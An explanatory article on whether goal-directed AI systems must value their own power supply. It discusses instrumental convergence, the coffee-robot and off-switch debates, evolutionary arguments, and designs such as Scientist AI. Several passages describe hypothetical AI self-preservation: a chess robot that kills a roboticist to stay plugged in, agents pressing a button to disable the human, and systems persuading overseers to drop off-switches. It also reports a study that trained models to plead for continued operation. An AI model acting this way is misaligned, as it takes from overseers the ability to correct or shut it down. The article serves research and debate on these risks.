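# Does an AI system need to value its own power supply in order to act?

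## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers, which stop without electricity. Many of these systems are goal-directed, which means that they choose actions according to how well the actions serve some outcome, such as winning a chess game or delivering a parcel. People disagree over whether such a system must also place some value on its own running. Many machines do useful work while somebody else supplies their power, which counts against the argument that a system must value its power supply because it would otherwise eventually stop.

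No one person first raised the question, and writers on AI have mostly come to it while working on other problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, treated it as a confusion to clear up while explaining how goals work. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, came to it by asking what very capable systems with different goals would have in common. Dan Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, came to it instead by doubting that ordinary machines have goals of their own.

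In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) defines values as systematic preferences, that is, criteria that consistently rank some options above others. Here, "value" has this meaning and does not imply feeling. A robot values a charged battery if its program counts the prospect of more charge in an action's favour when comparing possible actions.

### A robot, its battery and three claims

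Suppose that someone tells a battery-powered robot to fetch a cup of coffee from a café down the street. The robot has wheels, an arm, a camera, and a program that compares possible actions by how likely each is to end with coffee on the desk. Three claims about this robot sound alike:

1. The robot needs electricity.
2. Something has to act so that the robot gets electricity.
3. The robot has to value getting electricity.

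Every AI system physically needs electricity, whatever its goal and even if it has none. Something also has to act to provide it, since batteries do not refill themselves and even a solar panel needs someone to install and clean it. But an office worker can plug a robot in each evening, and a power company's staff can supply the electricity. The only claim in dispute is that the robot itself must value getting electricity, which does not follow from the other two.

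Heylighen, for another purpose, compares a river with a thirsty animal. A river needs water to run, but it does nothing to replenish itself when it dries up. The animal also needs water but will travel far to find a water hole, so only the animal has anything that corresponds to a value.

Animals nearly always value what they need to stay alive, which is probably why people so easily infer the value from the need. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay from Human Progress, argues that people are tempted to assume digital agents share an attachment to staying alive because, until recently, the only goal-directed agents anyone knew were products of natural selection. The essay's counterexample is the chess engine, which never resists a shutdown even when it is one move from checkmate. Bruiger calls it a non sequitur to go from "nothing can pursue a goal while switched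 off" to "AIs will act to keep themselves on". Even the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, taken alone, states only that an agent needs to keep running to achieve its goal.

The chess engine proves that a goal-directed program can need power without valuing it. It proves less about the coffee robot. A chess engine can only choose moves on a board, so it has no way to consider its power supply, whereas a robot that drives around a building may well have "go to the charger" among its options and a battery gauge among its inputs.

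### Two ways of standing still

Here, a system is inert when it does nothing toward a goal. Suppose a robot built to fetch coffee from a café stands motionless in the hallway. It may be unpowered because its battery is flat. Or it may be unmotivated, with a full battery, working motors and an accurate map of the street, but nothing in its program that ranks having coffee on the desk above not having it, and so nothing that selects one action over another.

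Being unmotivated is the less familiar condition, but philosophers have long discussed it. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom cites Hume to support the idea that intelligence does not by itself produce any particular motive, though he adds that the idea does not depend on Hume being right. The Human Progress essay describes the extreme case, an intelligence with no overarching ends that "simply sits there, understanding without striving".

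A charger will restart the unpowered robot but won't help the unmotivated one, which needs a goal. Any goal that favors some actions over others is enough, such as fetching coffee. A system therefore doesn't need to value its own running to have a reason to act, because its task provides one. Valuing staying powered would be a poor substitute for a task, since a robot with only that value would drive to the charger and stay there.

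If the worry is instead that the system would run out of power, the answer depends largely on who supplies the electricity and whether the task outlasts the battery. Valuing its power supply can help the system only while it has enough charge left to act.

Some writers would not accept that the two conditions are separate. Bruiger argues that the only true agents are systems that produce and maintain themselves, as organisms do, and that everything else has "no motivation at all, no goals of their own". Heylighen says something similar about large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, whose goals come from the user's prompt. On this view, the coffee robot has no motivation, because the goal belongs to the person who wants the coffee. This is a serious position on what it takes to have a purpose, but it doesn't change the engineering question, because the robot can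 deliver the coffee whether or not the goal is its own.

### Kinds of value

A final value is something a system pursues for its own sake. It is also called a terminal goal or, when values are being ranked, a higher value. The robot's final value is coffee on the desk. The person at the desk may want the coffee in order to stay awake, but the robot's program contains no purpose beyond delivering it.

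An instrumental value is something that a system pursues because it helps with something else. The robot instrumentally values reaching the café and finding the door unlocked. The dispute is about immediate instrumental values, which concern a system's present ability to run at all, such as electricity, working hardware and computing time. Battery charge is therefore an immediate instrumental value for the robot. The unlocked door is not, because a locked door would spoil the errand but the robot would keep running.

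How can a system value something that appears nowhere in its objective? Yudkowsky answers with a simple decision system built from four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. The system picks the action *A* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*A*) = Σ U(*O*) × P(*O* | *A*), summed over all outcomes *O*.

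In Yudkowsky's example, a system decides whether to give penicillin to a sister who has pneumonia. It assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. Her probability of living, and therefore the expected utility, is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so the system gives her the drug. The utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself, which matters only because it changes her probability of living. If the system came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would no longer have a reason to give the drug, but its final value would not change.

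The robot's utility function has one entry, for coffee. Battery charge matters only because it affects the robot's chance of returning with coffee, which is lower at 3 percent charge than at 60 percent. When a detour to the charger raises that chance, the detour has higher expected utility. Charge therefore has a derived value, which is an instrumental value that the system works out from its goal and its picture of the world, with no separate entry in its objective.

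Yudkowsky mentions people who think that an agent built to maximize only its genetic fitness would starve unless its designer added an explicit terminal value for eating. He points out that the same people don't spend all day opening car doors for fear of being stuck outside their cars. His argument seems right for an agent that understands what food does. But a robot whose model of the world leaves out its battery won't work out that it needs to charge, and it will stop halfway to the café even though its final value hasn't changed.

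Derived values also come with limits that the word "charge" does not convey. Yudkowsky observes that a person who needs to get into a car to reach the supermarket does not rip the door off with a steam shovel, though this would technically provide access. Likewise, a robot that unplugs the espresso machine to charge itself gets electricity but can't make the coffee it needed the electricity for. If the value of charging is properly derived from the goal of making coffee, the calculation includes that loss.

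A built-in drive, by contrast, is a tendency that designers place in a system and that operates without being worked out from the goal each time. The robot might have a rule that sends it to its dock whenever the battery falls below 20 percent. Heylighen describes many such tendencies in animals. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, with no need to reason about poison. The essay *Human values and AGI risk* identifies speed as the main practical difference. An intrinsic value prompts the behaviour at once, while an instrumental one requires the system to identify the goal, model the world and compare the alternatives first. The drawback of a built-in drive is that it is rigid. A taste for fatty food misleads people when the fatty food around them does not nourish them, and the 20 percent rule will send the robot back to its dock even if it is two metres from delivering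 the coffee.

People disagree about how much extra reasoning an agent needs if it values resources only as a means to other goals. One objection is that agents that value resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI, replies that any competent planner already has to fit long chains of subgoals together, so one more link should add little work. It points out that the best chess programs search more deeply for the winning move rather than letting separate urges, such as "protect the queen", compete for control.

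A drive also differs from a final value for charge. The 20 percent rule triggers a response and does nothing more. A robot that valued charge for its own sake would plan for it, and might hide a spare battery or keep the cleaner away from the socket.

Omohundro uses "drives" in another sense, for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in sufficiently advanced systems. Most of these tendencies would count here as derived value. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a felt urge. He says nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill out tax returns, even though filing them is useful.

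### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Most of the discussion draws on two theses from Bostrom's paper. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* stresses that this is a claim about which designs are possible, not which ones people will build.

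The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental values would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of these values starts with self-preservation and includes better reasoning and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the idea to driving, where people have many destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel.

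Orthogonality means that the coffee robot need not acquire a final value for staying powered, however intelligent it becomes. Bostrom says that designers could make some artificial agents that place no final value on their own survival. Convergence gives a reason to expect that many such agents would still value survival as a means to their goals, though the qualifiers "likely" and "wide range" allow for exceptions.

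Heylighen rejects both theses, arguing that no physical computer could evaluate the vast number of possibilities that a realistic utility function would have to cover. Others accept some convergence but dispute its extent. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences do not establish a version strong enough to support fears of AI seeking power over humanity. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that substantial extra premises are needed to get from the usefulness of self-preservation to AI systems resisting shutdown on a catastrophic scale. These three papers address much bigger claims than the idea that a robot is more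 likely to deliver coffee if it has more charge.

### Where the value could come from

An AI system may not value its own power supply, because other people provide the power. If an office worker keeps a robot charged, the robot can fetch coffee for years with nothing in its program about electricity. The worker, rather than the robot, values keeping it charged.

The value may instead come from reasoning. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, also from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a coffee-fetching robot would need no survival instinct to avoid an oncoming truck. It would only have to be smart enough to notice that it can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed. The page adds that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful.

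Designers can also build this value in on purpose, as they do on a small scale in robots that drive themselves to a charging dock. Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence, is the famous fictional example. The Human Progress essay argues that this is a bad law. It recommends that designers write goals that apply only while the system is running, and make AI indifferent to shutdown by authorized people.

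Training is the least clear source, because a system can acquire the value without anyone having written it down. Developers train language models by adjusting them over huge numbers of examples, and later often by rewarding good results. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Cheng Siong Chin (2026) reports a suggestion by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The group suggests that rewarding models mainly for correct final answers in mathematics and coding may also teach them to get around obstacles, such as a shutdown in the middle of a task. Chin treats this as a possibility, and so far it has not been confirmed.

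There is firmer evidence that deliberate training can produce the tendency. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained, on single question-and-answer examples, to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. One sample answer to "Are you alive?" grants that the model is not biologically alive but says that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested whether the training affected behavior in 36 new scenarios. In each, another model talked with the trained one for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. Of the versions they tried, training on answers of that kind had the strongest effect. A transcript that scored 8 contained clear pleading for continued operation but no refusal or deception.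 So a model can learn from examples to argue for its own operation, but someone wrote these examples for that purpose, and ordinary training may or may not contain enough similar ones.

It can be hard to tell these sources apart from the outside. A robot that returns to its dock at 20 percent charge could be following a designer's rule, repeating a trained habit, or calculating that it needs power to deliver coffee. These robots would behave differently if everyone in the office permanently stopped drinking coffee, because the one that charged only to deliver it would have no further reason to charge.

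## Systems whose power is kept on by others

An industrial robot arm that welds car doors runs on the factory's mains supply. Its program lists positions, speeds and weld times, and its controller continually corrects the arm's position. Nothing in the program ranks having power above not having it. Many of these arms have spring-loaded brakes that clamp the joints when the current stops, so that a heavy arm doesn't fall on somebody. The brakes don't restore the power, so an electrician has to do that before the arm can weld again.

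A robot arm that repeats fixed movements arguably has no goal, but a chess program does, since it compares moves by how likely they are to win. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich call this kind of goal "conditional, myopic, circumscribed, and non-reflective". It applies only once somebody starts a game, and it ends with that game. The program rations its clock time because running out loses the game, but the rules of chess don't cover the laptop's battery.

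Language models need far more electricity than a laptop, and supplying it is a large industry. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the biggest site it tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, could supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the load in an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth it. It also reports that some American developers are building gas-fired generation on site rather than wait for a grid connection. To be reliable, such a supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating equipment than the demand alone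 would suggest.

A language model in one of these buildings takes in text and computes what text should follow. It can write an essay on gas turbines, but when it answers a question about French verbs, no part of the calculation concerns whether the turbines are running. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, says that if nobody asks such systems anything, they'll "just sit there impassively until the end of time". Such a model has power but does nothing because it has no task. The remark fits a chatbot better than an agent, here a language model with tools and a standing task, which can keep working long after its user has left.

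### Self-sufficiency and degrees of autonomy

The welding arm lacks what robotics researchers call self-sufficiency. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier (1999) define this as an agent's ability "to sustain itself over extended periods of time" in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence*. For a robot, self-sufficiency includes maintaining its energy supply without human help, so a robot on a power cable is not self-sufficient, however long it runs.

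Pfeifer and Scheier also define a self-sufficient agent as one that can avoid irrecoverable deficits, which are shortfalls it can never make up. They imagine a robot that collects soda cans and recharges at a station. If it stays at the station too long, the cans pile up until it could not clear them even if it spent all its remaining time collecting. The robot has plenty of charge but is not self-sufficient, because self-sufficiency in this sense includes keeping up with its work. A robot that valued only charge would therefore not be self-sufficient.

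The definition covers what a robot can do and leaves open how it does it. The can collector might follow a built-in rule about its battery, or it might work out when to recharge from its goal of collecting cans. It handles only the last step of its power supply, plugging itself into an outlet that people at a power company keep live.

Pfeifer and Scheier use "autonomy" to mean freedom from external control, and they treat it as a matter of degree. No agent is fully autonomous, because every agent depends on its environment, and many also depend on other agents, which, unlike the environment, have intentions. A self-sufficient robot is more autonomous because it doesn't rely on another agent for energy. An agent can also control another better the more it knows about the other's internal state and how to change it. A factory welding arm has little autonomy, since the factory's staff can read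 its program and cut its power.

Depending on staff for power doesn't make the arm worse at welding, as long as they keep the power on. Anyone who might need to stop the arm quickly will probably prefer this arrangement.

### What selection favours

Wild animals have no one to maintain them. In November 2025, the engineer Eric Drexler published *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which, like the Human Progress essay, traces the expectation that machines will want to survive back to evolution. It also compares evolution with how developers select AI systems. Drexler published a revised version, *The Resource Frame*, in January 2026.

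The argument starts from the principle that the selection process determines what survives, and therefore what exists. Evolution selects whole organisms. Every living thing comes from an unbroken chain of DNA copying that goes back billions of years, and an organism that fails to maintain itself does not pass on its DNA. Self-preservation was therefore a precondition for everything else that animals evolved, including intelligence.

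AI developers select systems for how useful they are, not for how long they last. They adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it makes fewer errors on training tasks, and they keep the designs, training methods and datasets that produce useful systems. A half-trained model that performs badly still gives the training algorithm information about which way to adjust, whereas an animal that dies before breeding contributes nothing to later generations. Operators can also stop a model, copy it and start it again, so an AI system, unlike an organism, does not need to exist without interruption. Drexler concludes that organism-like survival drives do not arise by default in AI systems.

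He compares AI to domestic animals. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but they need people to manage them. A language model is a more extreme case, since it has never had to get its own power.

The most doubtful step is the inference that systems won't develop a drive to last because nobody scores them on lasting. Training can produce tendencies that nobody asked for if they raise the score. For example, an agent trained on long tasks may well learn to watch its computing budget if it gets no reward when the budget runs out halfway through. Drexler accepts that survival-oriented behaviour can come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for the results of its actions, and from imitation of the many people in the training text who want to go on living. He also accepts that instrumental convergence arguments are correct for systems that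 do act on final goals. He claims that such drives don't arise by default and that some highly capable designs can do without them. One such design would be enough to show that an AI system doesn't need to value its own power supply in order to act.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses evolutionary theory to make a much darker forecast. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later ones retain features of earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions, and that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish agents. Some of these agents would persuade their overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability. Others would make themselves essential to power grids or financial systems, so that people could not easily turn them off.

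Part of this argument rests on instrumental convergence rather than selection. Hendrycks argues that agents would become self-preserving because their ability to achieve their goals "depends on continuing to function". Selection would then spread the agents that were hardest to switch off.

Boudry and Friederich wrote largely in reply to Hendrycks. They point out that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. They think the important question is who controls reproduction, which for AI means who decides which systems to copy, release or discard. As long as people decide, they consider AI domesticated. They warn that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select for lethal systems.

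In their view, selection would produce selfish systems if AI went feral. Systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, with some variation between copies, and compete over many generations for resources such as computing time and money. Under those conditions, a system that secured its own electricity would leave more copies than one that relied on people to supply it. Nobody would have to intend this, and the systems would not have to understand it, just as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without understanding them.

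Boudry and Friederich doubt that ordinary commercial pressure could do the same thing while people are still nominally in charge. They cite aviation, where airlines competed fiercely and flying became safer because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They admit that AI is more opaque than an aircraft and has a far wider range of uses. The opacity seems the bigger problem for their comparison, because passengers hear about crashes, but a company buying an AI system may have no way to tell whether the system has a slight tendency to avoid shutdown.

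Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that hides its wish to survive from the people selecting it. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This works against an argument from selection alone, but it doesn't rule out that the system worked out the value of survival from some other goal, a possibility they leave outside their paper's scope.

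Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), which discusses a newer paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. They think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry agrees that the risk deserves attention but thinks it is further off than they suggest.

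### A predictor with no goal to protect

Some researchers want to design AI systems that don't value their own survival. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads one such project. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect instrumental convergence to make general-purpose AI agents preserve themselves. They propose a system called Scientist AI that would have no goal that self-preservation would serve.

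Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then averages over the theories to estimate P(*Y* | *X*), the probability that *Y* is the right answer to a question *X*. It keeps no memory between questions and has no lasting goal.

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts cases into classes does not, provided that its developers train it by log likelihood, a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose that it rains on 70 percent of days with a certain kind of sky. A forecasting program that gives rain the probability *q* on those days earns log *q* when it rains and log(1 − *q*) when it stays dry, so its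 average score is

0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*).

This is highest when *q* is 0.7, the true frequency, and the program gains nothing by favouring rain or sunshine. If its developers count every rainy day twice, the best answer rises to about 0.82. Bengio and colleagues would say the program now has a preference.

A predictor without preferences could estimate the chance that its own data centre will lose power tonight without favouring either outcome. A predictor must be running to be accurate, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that whether training for accuracy teaches it to stay running depends on what the training process rewards. In their design, the predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Nothing its predictions cause after release can affect that training run or the choice of which version to keep, so a version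 that somehow kept its servers running would get no credit for it.

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. For the harms they consider, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the probability of this is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training has favoured any of them, and *C* is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Those figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues argue that the real ones are small but have not measured them. The design also depends on a method for separating facts from mere claims in the training data, and the paper gives requirements for that method but no finished algorithm.

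People could also build an agent around the predictor. The 2025 paper describes software a user might write to repeatedly query the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and feed back the result. If the goal were the coffee robot's, an accurate predictor would predict that the agent would charge its battery. The loop would act on a derived value for electricity, even though the predictor would still have no preferences.

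If it works, Scientist AI would show that a system can make forecasts and check other systems' plans without valuing electricity. It is weaker evidence about goal-directed systems, because its designers deliberately left out the goal. The chess program is a better counterexample for goal-directed systems.

### Long tasks and power cuts

The chess program's goal ends with the game, but a supplied system with a longer task and more information may have reason to think about its power. Suppose a company gives an agent two weeks to sort its old invoices, and on the third day the agent reads that its servers will go down on Saturday night. An agent that plans well will save its work on Saturday afternoon or ask someone to move the job to another machine. It has worked out that finishing the job depends on its continuing to run, even though other people are responsible for keeping the power on.

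How much an AI system gains by valuing its own power supply depends on how reliable the outside supply is. If a finished job has a utility of 1, an unfinished job has a utility of 0, and a power failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the job, then protecting the supply perfectly can add at most 0.001 to the expected utility. A precaution that otherwise lowers the chance of success by more than that is not worth taking. If the outside supply never fails, the system gains nothing by valuing it.

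Power maintained by others can still fail. The IEA notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones, and grids also fail for more ordinary reasons. A power cut stops a model from running but usually does not destroy it, because its parameters remain in storage and technicians can load them onto another machine. The interruption may still ruin a task with a deadline. Valuing electricity would help only if the system had some warning and some way to respond. A welding arm has neither, so a strong preference for staying powered would not enable it to reset a tripped circuit breaker.

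An AI system therefore doesn't need to value its own power supply when someone else keeps the power on, as is the case for nearly every AI system now in use. When the people who supply the power leave, the work is often no longer needed. For example, if an office robot that serves coffee runs out of power over the Christmas holiday, nobody is there to want any. The harder case is a job that still matters in a place where nobody can bring power. The psychologist Masanao Toda imagined such a job for the Fungus Eater, a robot that mines uranium alone on a distant planet.

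## How a goal gives a system a reason to stay powered

A robot working alone on another planet has nobody to bring it electricity, so its program has to make it look for some. The robot's job can give it a reason to do so. If running out of power would leave the job unfinished, a system that plans ahead can come to value power as a means of finishing the job.

The best-known illustration is the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If a roboticist unplugs the robot, it plays no more games, so any future in which it is unplugged has very low utility. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore choose actions that make unplugging less likely. If it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying, the action with the highest expected utility may be to kill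 the roboticist, because the utility function includes no penalty for murder.

The robot has the same reason to harden its body, store its data in several places and make copies of itself. Copies make it less important to protect any one machine, since the others can go on playing. Omohundro still expects each copy to protect itself in most cases, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

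Unlike the chess program on a laptop, Omohundro's robot always has another game to win, and its possible actions include interfering with a roboticist.

Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. That seems right as long as the robot can affect whether it stays on. If its owner unplugs it every night and plugs it in again every morning, it loses only some games, so it has less reason to resist. Omohundro also mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, for which the argument fails.

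### A coffee errand with numbers

Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 1 if coffee reaches the desk and 0 if it doesn't. Its battery is low. If it leaves at once, it succeeds with probability 0.6, because the battery may die on the way. If it charges first, the probability rises to 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 is the chance that the café has closed. Charging therefore raises the robot's expected reward by 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35.

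The situation could differ in any one of three ways. A person might follow the robot and swap its battery if it dies. A second robot might set out for the café whenever the first one stops. Or the café might be in the lobby, close enough to reach on a low battery.

| Situation | Leave at once | Charge first | Value of charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone, café down the street | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
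| A person swaps the battery if it dies | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A second robot brings the coffee if the first stops | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Café in the lobby | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The robot runs on electricity in all four rows, but only in the top one does it have a reason to charge before leaving.

If the second robot completes only 80 percent of the trips it takes over, leaving at once succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.88, and charging is still worth 0.07. Charging keeps its full value of 0.35 if the reward is only for coffee that this particular robot delivers, because a second robot then doesn't help.

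One formula covers all these cases. Let *s* be the chance that the robot has power for as long as it needs it, *p* the chance of coffee if the robot keeps running, and *q* the chance of coffee if it stops. The overall chance of coffee is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*. If charging raises *s* from *s*₀ to *s*₁, then charging is worth

(*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*p* − *q*).

For the robot on its own, *p* is 0.95, *q* is 0 and *s* rises from about 0.63 to 1, which gives 0.35 again. The left-hand factor is zero when a person will swap the battery or the trip is short, since the robot will then have power whether or not it charges. The right-hand factor is zero when a second robot will bring the coffee anyway. It can be negative if the robot has a loud fan and its goal is a silent office, because it is then more likely to achieve that goal without power.

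### Four conditions

The formula describes the robot's real situation. For the robot to act on it, its planning also has to take that situation into account. A system will work out a value for its own power only if:

1. it represents its dependence on power, so that its model of the world predicts that it will stop acting when the charge is gone;
2. it looks far enough ahead to reach the point where a lack of power would matter;
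3. it can affect the supply, which means that some action open to it makes it likelier to have power when it needs it;
4. the result depends on it, so that the goal is less likely to come about if it stops.

A robot whose model leaves out the battery will predict 0.95 for both options, so the 0.35 won't affect its choice. Alignment Forum's *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an encyclopedia entry on Russell's line, likewise says that the agent needs enough "big-picture awareness" to recognize that the coffee won't arrive if it isn't operating. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, also concerns powerful systems with some ability to model the future effects of their actions.

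Even with the right model, a planner may fail to recharge if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the trip takes twenty minutes and the battery will die after fifteen. A planner that looks only ten minutes ahead can't predict whether it will get the coffee, so it needs a substitute measure of success, such as distance from the café. The charger is at the other end of the building, so going there counts as a step backwards by this measure. A planner with the same model that looked further ahead would predict its battery dying in the street. The choice also depends on how much the planner discounts later rewards.

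A more capable robot is more likely to model its battery and plan further ahead. But intelligence alone doesn't make the robot necessary to achieving its goal. If someone or something else can reliably do its job, a highly intelligent robot may have less reason to charge than a mediocre one working alone.

### The argument between Russell, LeCun and Zador

In 2019 the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a short *Scientific American* article that readers should not fear the Terminator. They said that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which intelligence does not itself produce. The article started a long argument on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

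Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, which is a mathematical model of choice made up of states, actions, chances of moving between states, and rewards. Its agent gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. The model includes a "human" who has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best policy includes pressing the button. If the human would switch the agent off on one trip in a hundred, and nothing else can go wrong, leaving the button alone gives an expected reward of 0.99, while pressing it gives 1. The model contains no hatred or survival instinct, and Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

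Stuart Russell was right about his model if pressing the button carries no penalty. But the agent gains only 0.01 by pressing it, so a small change in the objective could make it choose not to. Most of LeCun's replies are about such changes.

One reply was that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. This is correct for a single cup, because *p* and *q* are both 1 when the coffee is on the desk, so charge has no value. The reply doesn't help the human in Russell's model, because the agent presses the button before it fetches the coffee. It also depends on the goal having an end. "Keep a hot cup on the desk" lasts until somebody withdraws the instruction, and the chess robot's goal never ends. Even with one cup, a robot that is 99 percent sure it has delivered the coffee can gain up to 0.01 by staying on to check.

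LeCun also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared it to building cars without brakes, and he wanted a way to add more terms when problems appeared. A safeguard works in the toy model. A penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button reduces the payoff to 0.95, less than the 0.99 for leaving it alone. But staying on is still worth 0.01 to the agent, and it could get that in a way the safeguard doesn't cover, such as locking the door. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one at a time, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have finished.

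LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun said that the company stopped maximising clicks when it saw the bad effects, so people do correct objectives. Russell answered that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people, which LeCun had said only stupid people would do. Both points are fair. But Facebook's engineers could change the objective partly because the software could not stop them, so the case is weak evidence about a system that could.

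Safeguards do less to weaken a system's reason to get electricity than its reason to disable its off-switch. A rule against harming people or unplugging other machines limits how the coffee robot may get power, but the robot still has a reason worth 0.35 to use its own charger.

LeCun claimed that subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired objectives do. He asked why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others if this is wrong. Orangutans are weak evidence, because an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating anyone, in which case even a perfect planner in its place wouldn't try. In a system that maximises expected utility, a subgoal is worth exactly what it contributes to the goal. The coffee is worth 1 to the coffee robot, so charging can be worth at most 1, and in this example it is worth 0.35. A designer who adds a separate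 reward for charge can make it as large as they like, and that reward will still apply after the coffee arrives. LeCun is therefore right that derived values have a limit that hard-wired ones lack, but derived values below that limit can still determine what the system does.

He also said that the AI systems of the time learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. Such a system never compares leaving with charging, so it can't derive a value for charge while it works. It would have to learn the habit of charging during training.

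Zador questioned the word "optimal". He argued that outside a toy model, a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, perhaps from robots that people have built to protect themselves. A robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have endless alternatives to attacking people, such as putting a force field around its off-switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. Russell replied that the solution was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off.

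Zador's objection counts against the prediction that a coffee robot would kill people, but not against the robot having a reason to stay on, because the force field would also keep it on. Plugging into a charger would too, and would take far less effort than killing people or using a force field.

LeCun and Zador never denied that a planner with a fixed goal could work out a reason to keep running, but they thought designers could easily outweigh or remove that reason. Russell doubted this and concluded that people should stop building machines around a fixed objective that the machine treats as certain.

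### AIXI and the anvil

Even a perfect planner may fail to protect its power supply if its model of the world doesn't include the planner itself. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and initially gives simpler programs more weight. It then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted its observations, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers study it partly because its failures can't come from a shortage of computing power.

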